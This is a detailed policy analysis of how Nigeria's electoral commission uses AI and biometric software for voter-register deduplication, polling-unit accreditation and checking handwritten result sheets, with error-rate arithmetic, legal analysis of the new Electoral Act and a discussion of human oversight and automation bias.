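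ABIS is poorly suited to catching this kind of fraud because it looks for records that resemble each other, and an image generator can give every invented voter a different face. INEC would need to check whether each photograph shows a live person, and to look for officials who registered unusual numbers of people under the exceptional procedures. Invented voters cannot appear at a polling unit, so the immediate harm is an inflated register that voters have good reason to distrust.

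### How a voter finds out

Arizona State University's case study *Country Profile* describes sensible safeguards. ABIS only flags records, and authorised officers decide whether to remove them. INEC records the time of each decision and the officer's name, and voters can complain. These are INEC's own rules. The intergovernmental body International IDEA based the case study mainly on interviews with INEC's experts and did not test how well officers follow the rules.

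INEC does not seem to notify people individually when it removes them from the register, and relies on voters to check. It displayed the preliminary register in the wards from 9 to 15 October and put it online on 26 October. Voters can also check their details on INEC's Voter Verification System website. Innocent reported that the display and the website brought in about 311,000 complaints, of which INEC found 232,000 to be genuine. That is a good result for public scrutiny, but many complaints concerned fake or duplicate entries, and voters who never checked the register could not report that their names were missing.

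According to THISDAYLIVE, most complaints about missing names came from people who had moved. They registered again in their new town when they should have applied for a transfer, so ABIS found two records and INEC voided the second. A woman who registered in Kano in 2012 and again in Lagos in 2025 is therefore still registered in Kano. Amupitan advised such voters to check their old location, but registration there is of little use to many of them because they would have to travel across the country to vote.

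Voters have even less chance to appeal the 2.4 million deletions from the old register. INEC approved them on 9 November, more than three weeks after the ward display ended, and does not appear to have scheduled another display. A voter removed by mistake may not find out until the final register appears, a month before the presidential election, or until they reach the polling unit. Deleting a duplicate should leave the person with one valid record, which means far fewer than 2.4 million people are at risk. But INEC should at least text those who lose their only registration, if it has their numbers, and let them prove their identity at a local office before January.

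### Why an alert should not delete anyone

INEC's figures strongly support the forum's demand that people investigate every alert before anyone deletes a voter. If ABIS had deleted every record it flagged in the latest round, 50,278 people whom INEC later accepted as valid would have lost their registration.

Human judgment also matters when the software is right. In the case of the woman who moved to Lagos, ABIS correctly matched both records to one person. The match does not show where she lives now, so an officer needs to ask before choosing which record to keep.

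INEC could manage to review 1.5 million alerts. At two minutes each, the work would take about 50,000 hours, or a month of full-time work for roughly 300 officers. Two minutes is enough to compare two photographs and two sets of personal details but not to phone anyone, so officers would have to set doubtful cases aside.

It is harder to tell whether INEC reviewed the cases properly. It cleared 19% of the last 268,000 alerts and apparently none of the 1,277,052 it had confirmed earlier. It may have dealt with the obvious duplicates first. But if the earlier group contained mistakes at the same rate, INEC wrongly removed about 240,000 registrations. An independent auditor could find out by rechecking a few thousand of the earlier cases at random, which would be a good use of the audits the forum requested.

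### Face and fingerprint checks on election day

Matching is easier for BVAS than for ABIS because the voter has already given her identity. The device only has to compare her finger or face with the template stored under her name, which is called one-to-one matching. An impostor gets one comparison, or a few, so BVAS would stop nearly all impostors even with a false-match rate of one in 10,000. INEC can therefore use a lower match threshold than deduplication needs. It should do so, because the main danger at the polling unit is a false non-match that turns away a genuine voter.

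Tope Adenugba, an IT support specialist at INEC, told a conference in 2026 that a person whom BVAS cannot recognise gets no ballot paper, BusinessDay reported. He said that the device sometimes fails with people who registered in 2011 or 2014 and now look very different. INEC planned to fix this by having voters across the country update their biometric records, but it has postponed the exercise until after the elections because people objected that it was too close to the vote. The register will therefore still hold those voters' old photographs when they vote in January.

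INEC does not seem to publish how often BVAS rejects genuine voters. According to INEC, someone speaking on Amupitan's behalf in November 2025 called the device a "foolproof mechanism" and cited the 6,879 devices used in Anambra. The main supporting figure was that more than 99% of polling-unit results had reached IReV on election day, which is evidence of how well BVAS uploads results, not how well it recognises faces.

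If BVAS rejected 1% of genuine voters, then with 100 million people on the register and the 2023 turnout of about 27%, it would turn away about 270,000 people, or between one and two per polling unit. The true rate may be much lower, because a voter who fails the fingerprint check can still pass the face check. If 5% of voters failed the fingerprint check and 2% failed the face check, and the failures were unrelated, only one voter in a thousand would fail both. The failures are probably somewhat related, since a farmer who registered in 2011 may have both worn fingertips and a face that has aged since then.

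One remedy would be to let officials accredit a rejected voter by hand, using her card and photograph. Amupitan has ruled out a return to manual accreditation, which he called vulnerable to human interference. His concern is reasonable, because a dishonest official could accredit dozens of absent voters by claiming that the machine had failed. A limited exception might work if party agents countersigned each case and INEC published the number of cases at every polling unit, but six weeks is very little time to introduce one.

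BVAS also does less against fraud than INEC has suggested in speeches. A man with five registrations has a template under each, so the device would correctly recognise him every time, although Amupitan has assured voters that it will prevent multiple voting. Distance, the ink on his finger and the need for five voter cards would hinder him, but only deduplication removes the extra records. BVAS may also accept an impostor and reject the real voter if an official has replaced the voter's photograph with the impostor's.

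### Whose faces the software gets wrong

An editorial in Leadership, which allAfrica republished in November, warned that ABIS could strike off rural women, displaced people and manual labourers in the north because sun and hard work alter faces and wear down fingerprints. The concern is reasonable, but it applies mostly to BVAS. Worn fingerprints usually make two records of the same person look less alike, which hides duplicates from ABIS. The same mismatch on election day can prevent a labourer from voting.

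In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 face-matching algorithms and found that many produced 10 to 100 times as many false matches for some groups as for others. False match rates were high for West African, East African and East Asian faces and low for Eastern European ones. Women generally had more false matches than men. Differences in false non-matches were much smaller.

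More recent British tests, whose results became public in December 2025, found a similar pattern in software that police use to search photographs. At one setting, the software produced false matches in 5.5% of searches for Black people and 0.04% of searches for white people. The rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men. Searching a large collection for one face resembles what ABIS does, so these findings are more worrying for deduplication than for BVAS.

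These findings do not show that ABIS has the same fault. Algorithms differ widely, and fingerprints can correct many face-matching errors. But if a supplier measured its error rate on mostly European faces, the true rate in Nigeria could be far higher. If it were ten times higher, the 1,000 false alerts at the high threshold in the example would become 10,000. INEC could avoid this by using Nigerian photographs to set the threshold, though a single threshold might still flag more women than men.

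The commission already has much of the data it needs to check. It could break down the 50,278 cleared registrations by sex, age and state, and compare them with all the records that ABIS examined. For BVAS, it could use the mock accreditation of 28 November, which covered 17,676 polling units. Amupitan called it a diagnostic test and reported how quickly it went. People who registered in 2011 would find it more useful to know how many genuine voters the device failed to recognise, by age and year of registration.

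## AI and the counting of results

INEC also wants software to check the result sheets that presiding officers fill in by hand. At the 2023 turnout, an average polling unit would produce about 150 votes, and one misread sheet could delay all of them.

### Reading a handwritten sheet

Presiding officers already send IReV a photograph of each Form EC8A. For 2027, INEC has added an electronic version, EEC8A, into which officials enter the same figures. INEC's publicity director, Victoria Eta-Messi, said on 26 November that the system would block an upload if the electronic figures did not match those on the paper form, allAfrica reported.

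To make that comparison automatically, software has to read the paper. Handwriting software typically straightens the photograph, finds the boxes of the table and passes the contents of each box to a neural network trained on labelled handwriting. The network assigns a probability to each possible digit. It might rate a hurried stroke as 70% likely to be a 1 and 28% likely to be a 7, and the program would then record a 1. Carefully designed software sends such doubtful cases to a person for review.

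If the program's reading differs from the typed figure, the officer may have mistyped the figure, someone may have altered the sheet, or the program may have misread a correct sheet. A person has to look at the photograph to find out which.

### What INEC uses already

Reports disagree about how much of this is already in use. International IDEA's case study says the commission already uses AI to check, before collation begins, that the figure sent to IReV matches the sheet. It also mentions software that monitors whether uploads are complete and how the system performs at peak load. Innocent reported on 25 September that INEC had begun using AI to detect discrepancies. But his newspaper, The Sun, wrote on 6 October of plans to deploy AI and on 22 October that INEC was exploring its use.

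INEC's technology director, Lawrence Bayode, described software that would pause an upload when the electronic entries conflicted with the scanned form. EconoTimes' *Nigeria’s INEC Director Describes AI Check for 2027 Election Results* (2026) called this check "proposed" and noted that other reports did not make clear whether they were about the same system. Three days later, Agbo's *2027 election results will be decided by Nigerians, not algorithms* (2026) reported that INEC had integrated automated AI auditing tools into its verification of results.

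Amupitan has since announced a system that blocks results with arithmetic errors or more votes than accredited voters, according to NigerianEye's *INEC Introduces Verification System to Detect Inconsistent Election Results* (2026). Those checks need only simple arithmetic once someone has typed in the figures. INEC may therefore have working fixed checks but a less settled plan for software that reads photographs.

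allAfrica's *INEC Must Open Its AI System to Independent Audit Before Touching Results* (2026) reports that Atiku, now the presidential candidate of the African Democratic Congress, wrote to Amupitan in November to ask what triggers a flag, who set the threshold, who can change it and what happens to a result after it is flagged. He also asked INEC to show independent experts the source code, training data and decision logs before the mock exercise on 28 November, and to give parties a live view of flagged and blocked uploads. The Obidient Movement, which supports Obi, complained in September that INEC had not explained what problem the technology was meant to solve, according to allAfrica. These are reasonable questions, although both candidates lost in 2023 and have an interest in casting doubt on the commission.

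Amupitan has said that security concerns prevent INEC from disclosing some details. The case study describes a policy of "guided transparency", under which INEC would publish the results of independent tests and explain what its systems do, but withhold technical details that an attacker could exploit. This would largely address Itodo's warning to the forum about opaque AI platforms for election results, but only if INEC publishes the test results, which it does not yet seem to have done.

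### If software misreads 1% of the sheets

Each of the 176,846 polling units produces one presidential sheet, so an error rate of 1% would mean about 1,768 misread sheets. The effect on a national total depends mostly on the direction of the errors. If each error changed a candidate's count by 100 votes, the total would shift by about 176,800 votes if all the errors went the same way, but they would mostly cancel out if they were equally likely to add or subtract votes.

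| Direction of the errors | Effect on the candidate's national total |
|---|---|
| Up and down equally often, at random | Usually less than 8,400 votes either way |
| 60% down and 40% up | About 35,400 votes lost |
| All down | About 176,800 votes lost |

Random errors largely cancel out, so their typical combined size grows only with the square root of their number. For 1,768 errors of 100 votes each, that is about 4,200 votes (100 × √1,768). Even the worst case in the table is far smaller than Tinubu's 1.8 million-vote lead in 2023.

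Real errors are unlikely to be perfectly random, though. A program that misses the first digit of "312" takes 300 votes from a candidate, but it cannot take that many from a rival who has only 12. This kind of error therefore hurts candidates most where they are strongest. Errors may also cluster in places where officers photograph sheets by torchlight, and those places may favour one party.

Errors are also less likely to cancel out in smaller contests. A seat in the House of Representatives covers about 490 polling units on average, so a 1% error rate would affect about five sheets. If all five errors went against the same candidate, she would lose 500 votes, enough to decide a very close race.

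These errors would enter the official totals only if tired collation officers began copying the software's figures instead of reading the paper sheets. False alarms are the more immediate problem. If the software held up every sheet it misread, it would delay results from polling units with about a million registered voters. Fifty trained people could clear 1,768 alerts in about three hours at five minutes each, so INEC could manage this if it had the staff ready on the night.

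### Accuracy on Nigerian sheets

INEC does not appear to have published an error rate for software that reads Form EC8A. BusinessDay quoted Temitope Asama, a machine learning researcher, as saying that vendors should publish their models' accuracy, bias and limitations.

A vendor's accuracy figure could easily mislead, because accuracy per number differs from accuracy per sheet. If a sheet has 30 numbers and the software reads each correctly 99.9% of the time, about 3% of sheets will contain at least one error. To get 99% of sheets entirely right, the software could misread only about one number in 3,000.

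Independent groups already use AI to read the sheets. allAfrica described the work of Mundx Analytics, a Nigerian company that followed the Osun governorship election in August. Its system takes each sheet from IReV, identifies the polling unit, reads the figures, runs several checks and adds up the results. The company said it had covered 97.7% of the election, but that figure doesn't show how many sheets the software read correctly. Mundx ties its figures to the original records, so anyone who doubts a number can look at the photograph. Other result platforms should do the same, since Itodo's objection to opacity applies to them as much as to INEC.

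Reporters at Premium Times made the best-known attempt to transcribe the 2023 sheets, without using AI. They spent weeks reading presidential sheets from 1,116 of the 1,211 polling units in Obio/Akpor, a local government area in Rivers State.

| | Tinubu (APC) | Obi (Labour Party) |
|---|---|---|
| INEC's declared result, all units | 80,239 | 3,829 |
| Premium Times' count, 1,116 units | 17,158 | 73,311 |

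The 95 missing sheets cannot explain the difference. Adding them could only raise Obi's count, which was already about 19 times his declared total. Tinubu would have needed an average of 664 votes from each missing unit to reach his declared total, more than the number of registered voters in the average Nigerian polling unit. Some of the sheets showed signs of alteration, which could affect the exact figures, but only a very large amount of misreading could close the gap.

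INEC could use those 1,116 sheets to test its software. Two people would transcribe each sheet separately, a third would settle any differences, and INEC would compare their figures with the software's. It should add sheets from other states, since handwriting and lighting vary. If the true error rate were 1%, a test on 2,000 sheets would usually estimate it to within half a percentage point.

### Impossible results and unusual ones

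A rule check looks for figures that cannot all be right. If 210 people voted at a unit where BVAS accredited 200, something is wrong, whichever party benefited. The same is true if the parties' votes do not add up to the total of valid votes. An alert can be mistaken if the software misread a digit or the BVAS machine has not sent all its accreditation data, but a person can check this from the records. Rule checks also miss fraud when the invented figures are consistent, such as a result of 150 votes to 45 at a unit with 200 accredited voters.

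A statistical alarm flags results that differ from most others, such as very high turnout or one candidate winning nearly every vote. It can catch invented results that add up correctly, but it also flags genuine results from places where voters happen to agree.

An alarm that flags unusual vote shares can flag genuine results. In a hypothetical village, 226 of 230 voters choose a candidate from the next town. He averages 55% in polling units across the state, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. His 98% in the village is 2.9 standard deviations above that average, so an alarm set at 2.5 standard deviations would flag the result sheet even though every vote on it is genuine. If vote shares followed a bell curve, the same setting would flag 1.2% of honest polling units, or about 2,200 nationwide. Extreme shares are more common in Nigeria than a bell curve predicts because many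 communities vote as a bloc. In 2023, for example, Obi won about 95% of the vote in Anambra, his home state.

Comparing the village with its neighbours would make a false alarm less likely, since they probably like the candidate too. But it would also make the alarm more likely to flag a city polling unit whose voters mostly come from another part of the country. The sensible response to a statistical alarm is to compare the result sheet with the BVAS count and the copies held by police officers and party agents. If they agree, the result should stand, even if it looks unusual.

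Neither check, applied to individual polling units, would have caught what happened in Obio/Akpor, where the sheets mostly supported Obi but the declared total for the whole area did not match them. According to INEC (2026), Amupitan told an audience at Chatham House that an audit after 2023 had found the core problem at the collation centres. Software that reads sheets would therefore be most useful if it added up the results for each ward and local government area and compared the sum with what the collation officer announced. INEC has said much less about doing this than about checking the sheets on their way to IReV.

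### What happens to a blocked sheet

Amupitan also told Chatham House that an inaccurate polling-unit result "will not go to IReV at all", and argued that citizens could then trust whatever they saw there. But this would hide from the public the sheets it has most reason to inspect. Premium Times found the altered sheets from Obio/Akpor because INEC had uploaded them.

Blocking uploads also conflicts with the communiqué, which allAfrica reported in October as opposing the automatic rejection or suspension of anomalous results. Blocking an upload automatically suspends the result, even if a person reviews it an hour later.

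If the machine rejects a presiding officer's result in front of an impatient crowd, she may be tempted to change the figures until it accepts them. It would be safer for INEC to publish every result sheet immediately and mark the doubtful ones as under review. The officer and the party agents should sign any correction, and the first version should remain visible.

### What the Electoral Act says

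Lawmakers fought over electronic transmission until shortly before the bill became law. The House of Representatives passed its stricter version on 23 December 2025, and the Senate departed from it on 4 February 2026, according to PLAC. allAfrica's *Senate Amends Electoral Act to Accommodate Electronic Transmission of Results With Conditions* (2026) reports that the Senate accepted electronic transmission six days later but kept the paper fallback. The Senate leader, Opeyemi Bamidele, defended the compromise by arguing that IReV was never a collation platform. Tinubu praised lawmakers for preventing "potential hacking" when he signed the bill.

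allAfrica reported that transmission would remain "optional". That is not what section 60(3) of the National Assembly's Act says. The presiding officer "shall electronically transmit" the result once she has signed and stamped the form, and an officer who wilfully breaks the rule faces a fine of at least 500,000 naira, at least six months in prison, or both.

Which record prevails depends on what went wrong.

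| What happens | What the Act provides |
|---|---|
| The upload fails because of "communication failure" | The signed Form EC8A is the primary source for collation and declaration (section 60) |
| The upload succeeds and agrees with the collated figures | The officer may collate and announce the result (section 62) |
| Someone disputes the result because the paper and the upload differ | The officer uses the original result, the data on the BVAS device, and the accreditation data and result sent from the polling unit (section 62) |
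| There are more votes than accredited voters | The presiding officer cancels the unit's result (section 51) |
| INEC's software blocks the upload | No specific rule, although INEC may set transmission procedures that comply with section 60 |

The Act does not rank the four records that an officer must use when the paper and uploaded results differ. Before the 2023 vote, INEC read similar wording in the old law to mean that the transmitted result would settle a dispute over the paper. The Supreme Court has since treated manual collation as the primary basis for results, according to PLAC. Under the new Act, Form EC8A shall "at all times" remain the primary source. Those words appear in the exception for failed transmission, so they probably apply only there, but a lawyer defending an altered paper sheet would surely argue for a wider meaning.

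Even so, a successful upload can be useful. IReV holds a photograph of the form that the officer and agents signed. If the form that reaches the ward differs from the photograph, that is good evidence that someone changed or replaced it on the way.

Petitioners may also have a stronger case than they did in 2023. PLAC explains that courts then refused to cancel elections over missing uploads because the duty to upload appeared only in INEC's regulations and guidelines. That duty is now in the Act. However, section 139 still protects elections from being cancelled over certain defects, and The Guardian Nigeria notes that the Act does not specify the standard of proof for challenging a claim of communication failure. The newspaper expects tribunals to reach conflicting decisions at first.

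INEC could make false claims of this kind easier to expose by publishing, before 16 January, what it knows about network strength at polling units. Its staff visit the units before every election to find the strongest network for uploads, an INEC IT specialist told the conference that BusinessDay covered. If an officer then reported no signal at a unit where staff had found a strong one, that would be a reason to investigate her, but not proof that she lied, because networks do fail on busy days.

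### Audits, stress tests and the mock exercise

The forum asked INEC for a written protocol that follows a result from start to finish, covering how officials capture the paper form, how AI extracts the figures, how the result is transmitted, who verifies and collates it, and how officials resolve discrepancies. It also wanted independent audits and stress tests, and verification of vendors' claims about their products.

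News Central reported that INEC's technology review covered redundancy (spare systems that take over when one fails), penetration testing (hiring people to try to break in) and disaster recovery. It also reported that INEC was considering a mock presidential election to test accreditation, transmission and viewing under realistic conditions. According to the case study, INEC plans to have professional bodies such as the Nigeria Computer Society review its AI systems independently. It is unclear whether any of them has examined the results software.

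The mock exercise took place on 28 November in 17,676 polling units, a tenth of the total, and tested accreditation and the transmission of results. Amupitan was impressed by the exercise in Jos, but allAfrica found uneven turnout there, which some residents blamed on poor publicity. Low turnout weakens the test of accreditation more than the test of uploads, because a polling unit uploads one sheet per contest however many people vote.

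The exercise was still much smaller than the election will be. On 16 January each polling unit will have separate results for the president, the Senate and the House of Representatives, or about 530,000 sheets altogether, which is 30 times as many as in the exercise if each unit there sent one. INEC could cheaply test its servers at full scale by having computers send them half a million dummy sheets in one evening. It should set up the test as a presidential election because, according to the case study, a configuration error caused the failed presidential uploads of 2023, and a test with other settings could miss such an error.

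The most useful figures for outsiders would be the share of result sheets that arrived, how long they took to arrive, and how many correct sheets the software stopped by mistake.

### Cyberattacks

As of late 2026, the strongest AI models can find unknown flaws in software and break into company networks with little or no human help. An attack on INEC that once needed a large team of specialists may now need only a few people and a modest budget. Defenders can use the same models to find the flaws first. According to allAfrica, Amupitan told the forum that AI could help INEC detect denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website with traffic until it stops working, and attempts to guess passwords. Since models improve every few months, a penetration test from the summer is already somewhat outdated.

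An intruder who replaced images on IReV would not change the paper forms or the copies that agents and police officers hold. Tinubu's concern about hacking is therefore a good argument for keeping the paper forms but a weak one against uploading photographs of them.

Knocking IReV offline may be easier and more damaging. If officers cannot upload results, they may claim the exception for communication failure, and collation would continue from paper that the public cannot see. OAL has noted that the Act does not say whether congested servers count as communication failure. An attacker who changed no figures could therefore still help people who planned to alter results at collation centres.

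### Yiaga Africa's parallel check

Outside groups that read result sheets from the IReV portal depend on INEC to upload them. When INEC declared the presidential result in 2023, only a quarter of the sheets were visible, according to the EU Election Observation Mission's *Second Preliminary Statement* (2023). Yiaga Africa can check results without the portal by using parallel vote tabulation.

Yiaga Africa chooses a random, representative sample of polling units and sends observers to watch each one all day. The observers report the count that the presiding officer announces, and statisticians use these reports to estimate each candidate's share of the vote. In 2023 it sent 3,014 observers in pairs to 1,507 polling units and based its findings on reports from 1,454 of those units.

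Such a small sample can work because the margin of error depends mainly on how many units are in it and how much they differ:

margin ≈ 1.96 × s / √n

Here *s* is the standard deviation of a candidate's share across polling units and *n* is the number of units sampled. If *s* is 30 percentage points, 1,454 units give a national margin of error of about 1.5 points. An average state has about 39 units in the sample, so its margin of error is about 9 points.

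Yiaga Africa's national estimates were in line with the result INEC declared. But the group found the declared results in Imo and Rivers inconsistent with its own figures, and said INEC needed fundamental reform, according to THISDAY's *Imo, Rivers Presidential Election Results Inconsistent with Our Observations, Yiaga Africa Reveals* (2023). Realnews Magazine's *YIAGA Africa says figures it recorded during presidential election different from INEC's* (2023) gives the figures for Rivers.

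| Party in Rivers | INEC's result | Yiaga Africa's estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| APC | 44.2% | 21.7% ± 5 | 16.7% to 26.7% |
| Labour Party | 33.4% | 50.8% ± 10.6 | 40.2% to 61.4% |
| PDP | 16.9% | 22.2% ± 6 | 16.2% to 28.2% |

INEC's figure for the APC in Rivers is far above Yiaga Africa's range, and its figure for the Labour Party is well below. Premium Times reached a similar conclusion by a different method, so a sampling fluke is an unlikely explanation. If Premium Times's count for Obio/Akpor replaced INEC's, Obi would have won Rivers by about 76,000 votes instead of losing it by about 57,000. The APC's share would still be about 32%, above Yiaga Africa's range, so Obio/Akpor may not have been the only place with a wrong total. Correcting the Obio/Akpor total would have cut Tinubu's national lead by only about 63,000 votes.

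A parallel check cannot settle a presidential race that one candidate wins by a point or two, or show which official changed a total. It starts from the count at the polling unit, so it would not reveal that voters had been paid or threatened. Officials may also behave better at units where observers are present, which would make the sample look cleaner than the country as a whole. That would make a large mismatch with the official result more telling, because it would mean that honest polling-unit counts were changed during collation.

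## What human oversight requires

Human oversight means that a responsible person, not the software, makes each decision that affects a vote or a result. INEC has endorsed this principle many times, but how well it protects voters depends on what that person does and when.

With approval, the software only makes recommendations, and nothing changes until an officer decides. If ABIS flags a woman's registration, she stays on the register until someone has compared the records and chosen to remove her. With a veto, the software acts unless a person stops it. For example, it might delete every flagged record at midnight except those an officer had marked to keep. With later review, the software acts and people check its decisions afterwards, often because somebody has complained. *AI Can Do It. But Who Gave It Permission?* (2026), an AfricaBusiness.com article, relays similar OECD categories,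 which describe the human as "in", "on" or "out of" the loop.

Only approval strictly fits the definition. A veto or later review takes less staff time and is good enough where mistakes are easy to undo. Neither is enough when a voter could wrongly lose their registration, because restoring it after the election would be too late for them to vote.

### INEC's uses of AI, by the cost of a mistake

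| Use | What a mistake can cost | Who acts first | Arrangement that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery routes | Materials arrive late | Staff, with a suggested route | Veto |
| Research tool for staff | An official applies the wrong rule | Staff | Approval by the user |
| Chatbot for voters | A voter follows wrong instructions | Software | Later review, using approved documents |
| Disinformation monitor | INEC calls a genuine clip fake | Not yet clear | Approval |
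| ABIS | A voter loses her registration | An officer | Approval |
| BVAS | A voter gets no ballot paper | Software | Approval, or a veto on the spot |
| Result checks | A result is late, and people doubt it | Software, if it blocks the upload | Approval |

Human oversight is easiest in delivery planning, because a driver who knows that a bridge is down can ignore the suggested route. allAfrica's *Ai Won't Decide Outcome of 2027 General Election* (2026) reports that the systems Amupitan described to the forum would also monitor warehouse stock and predict demand for non-sensitive materials, a category that excludes ballot papers and result sheets. Agbo reported that, as evidence that route planning works, Amupitan cited reports by observers and civil society groups that materials had gone out earlier in recent elections. The improvement may well be real, but INEC does not seem to have published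 a comparison that separates the software's effect from that of better management.

INEC's AI Roadmap for 2025 to 2027 lists four pilot projects, according to International IDEA's case study. One, the Polling Resource Optimization Engine, would plan routes, predict turnout and help allocate staff and materials to polling units. If gunmen kept a ward's voters at home in 2023 but voting there is safe in 2027, a program trained on the 2023 turnout might allocate the ward too few machines. An officer who knows the area should have to approve any cut below the normal allocation.

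A private research system for staff would find and cite passages in INEC's policies and records, so a careful user could check the original. AskINEC, the chatbot, would answer voters' questions from approved documents, at first in English and later in Hausa, Yoruba, Igbo and Pidgin. Staff can approve the documents but not every answer, and INEC has set deadlines for correcting errors according to their urgency. The last pilot, the Disinformation Detection Platform, would scan social media and news sites and alert fact-checkers.

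The case study treats ABIS and the result checks as current uses, so the list of pilots omits the uses where mistakes would do the most harm. INEC's written procedure for ABIS requires approval by a named officer. BVAS is harder to reconcile with INEC's principle. Amupitan has acknowledged that it contains AI, and since officials may not accredit a rejected voter by hand, the software makes a decision that affects a vote. INEC may be right to prefer this to the risk of fraud, but it should then admit that accreditation is an exception to its principle and publish how many people the device rejects.

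Software that blocks an upload acts before anyone has looked at the result. Atiku wrote that AI must have no automated power to "delete, alter or permanently block a result", allAfrica reported. This limit is sensible, but the word "permanently" would still allow a temporary block. In a close race, people may stop trusting a result that goes missing for six hours, even if it then appears unchanged.

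### The policy on election technology

INEC's *Policy on Election Technology Acquisition and Deployment (PETAD)* (2025) set a written rule on human oversight a year before the forum. The policy took effect on 25 September 2025 and covers everything from voting equipment to AI. Its AI clause requires software to complement human decisions without replacing them, and requires INEC to build in human checks so that automated errors do not affect the outcome. It also calls for rigorous testing of AI used in accreditation, monitoring and collation, and for periodic audits for bias against any group of voters. Taken literally, the clause would entitle a voter whom BVAS wrongly rejects to some human check.

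PETAD is based partly on the Electoral Act of 2022, which the National Assembly has since replaced. PETAD probably still applies because it also cites INEC's constitutional power to regulate its own procedure.

The clause is vague about what a human check involves. It sets no maximum error rate and no penalty for skipping the check, and it does not specify which officer must carry it out. An official who confirmed 2,000 alerts in an hour without reading them could claim to have complied. In October INEC promised to adopt a "binding human oversight principle", according to allAfrica's *INEC, Others Seek Safeguards Against Ai Threats to 2027 Elections* (2026). Since PETAD already states the principle, the new promise will add little unless INEC fills these gaps.

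PETAD requires staff to pilot a technology in "real electoral environments", record and fix its faults, and submit a formal report. The full Commission must approve that report before the technology goes into national use.

Albania's experience supports this rule. International IDEA's *From pilot to policy* describes how the country's election commission tested software that read ballots through a camera during partial mayoral elections in 2025. The commission used it in only 3% of polling locations and also counted the ballots there by hand. The software did well at first, but later in the night tired workers held ballots up too briefly and it counted some votes twice. It also missed valid ballots whose marks had faded with handling. A laboratory test with fresh ballots and rested staff would probably have missed both faults, and the hand count meant staff did not have to rely on the software's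 figures.

INEC does not seem to have announced an approved pilot report for the software that compares typed results with photographs of the sheets. EconoTimes noted that Bayode did not say in October whether the check had been through these steps. PETAD does not require INEC to publish the report, so INEC may have approved one privately. The Osun election in August would count as a real electoral environment if the software ran during it. The mock exercise on 28 November is a doubtful substitute, since nobody had anything to gain by altering a sheet. If INEC has no approved report by 16 January, it could still run the software alongside the human process and study its alerts afterwards, as long as the software cannot hold back any results.

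### Who supervises the software

INEC approved its AI Division on 22 May 2025, although allAfrica presented it as new in November 2026. The division's purposes included central governance of AI, risk management and better use of existing technology, according to Oloniruha in *INEC creates AI division to harness elections*.

The Division both promotes AI projects and assesses them. It drafts each proposal, including the section on risks. The proposal then goes to the committee in charge of information technology and the voter registry, which also oversees compliance with PETAD, and finally to the full Commission. Everyone involved before the final vote therefore has some stake in INEC's technology doing well. International IDEA reports that Australia's electoral commission has tried to address this problem by appointing one official to lead AI development and another to oversee responsible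 use.

INEC's Roadmap proposes a separate AI Oversight and Ethics Committee, which INEC does not appear to have set up yet. Its members would come from the technology, legal, operations and voter education departments, along with an AI consultant and representatives of civil society. The committee would also receive early complaints. The outside members would be useful if they could see the evidence and publish a dissent. The Obidient Movement alleges that officials who managed INEC's technology in 2023 still hold critical positions, according to allAfrica's *Obidient Movement Queries INEC's Proposed Deployment of Ai for 2027 Elections* (2026). Their experience of the failure that year might help them prevent another, but they would have difficulty convincing the public that they had done so.

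The governance framework should settle some of these questions. In September, Amupitan said that INEC had developed one based on human oversight, transparency, accountability, data protection and cybersecurity (Innocent, 2026, *INEC deploys AI to detect errors, fake results*). On 6 October, when INEC was still finalising its AI policy, he mentioned a "five-pillar" framework (Babalola, 2026, *INEC moves to use AI in election result verification*). These are presumably the same five pillars. His list of principles for the forum eight days later included integrity and public auditing.

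INEC had adopted the framework by 1 December but does not seem to have published it by 6 December. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether it still includes public auditing, or whether it requires approval, a veto or later review for any particular use.

### Whether people catch the software's mistakes

A reviewer who must approve every alert protects voters only if she notices when an alert is wrong. People tend to go along with a machine's advice, or to stop looking for problems it has not flagged, which psychologists call automation bias.

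In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simulated cockpit. Students with a computer aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while those without one missed 3% of the same events. When the aid gave a wrong instruction that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time.

Training and experience help only partly. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from AI. When the suggestion was correct, the least experienced radiologists were right 80% of the time and the most experienced 82%. When it was wrong, their accuracy fell to 20% and 46%.

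Research on passport photographs is closer to what INEC's officers do. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White and colleagues (2015) showed people a photograph and a list of similar faces picked out by software, and asked whether any was the same person. Participants were wrong about half the time when the photographs were of adults. Passport staff who used such software at work did no better than students, but specially trained examiners did better by about 20 percentage points. INEC's officers can also compare names and fingerprints, so they should make fewer mistakes. The study is still a good argument for giving the hardest cases to a small, well-trained team.

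Unlike some other studies, *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) found that people were no more likely to follow an algorithm's advice than a human expert's. Its three experiments in the Netherlands involved about 2,850 people, including civil servants. The finding is only mildly reassuring, since a voter loses her registration if the officer accepts bad advice from either source.

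Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 such policies and concludes that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight required of them. Green argues that a formal human check can then do harm, because it makes faulty software look legitimate and lets the agency and its supplier blame the official who approved the mistake. He would require an agency to show, before using the software, that the software suits the decision and that the proposed human check works.

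This criticism fits INEC fairly well, since in its speeches it tends to answer worries about AI by promising that humans will stay in control. The criticism is weaker against human review itself, which saved 50,278 registrations in the latest round. But if INEC's officers caught only half of the false matches, they wrongly removed about 50,000 others.

### Time to disagree

Careful checking takes a great deal of staff time. INEC removed about 2.78 million records as invalid after the 2021–22 registration round. If an officer spent two minutes on each, the work would take about 93,000 hours:

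2,780,756 × 2 ÷ 60 ≈ 93,000

| Time per record | Total hours | Officers needed to finish in a month |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 7,700 | 48 |
| 2 minutes | 93,000 | 580 |
| 10 minutes | 463,000 | 2,900 |

The last column assumes 160 working hours a month. With ten minutes per record, an officer would have time to phone the voter, but ten seconds is barely enough to glance at two photographs and click. Most alerts are probably correct, so an officer under pressure to finish would have little reason to slow down. If 3% of alerts were false matches, an officer spending two minutes on each record would see about seven false matches and 233 genuine problems in an eight-hour day.

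An auditor could search INEC's existing log of decisions for officers who rush, such as anyone who confirmed 300 alerts in an hour. The log would also help expose officials who deliberately abuse their access, as INEC suspects some of its staff of doing.

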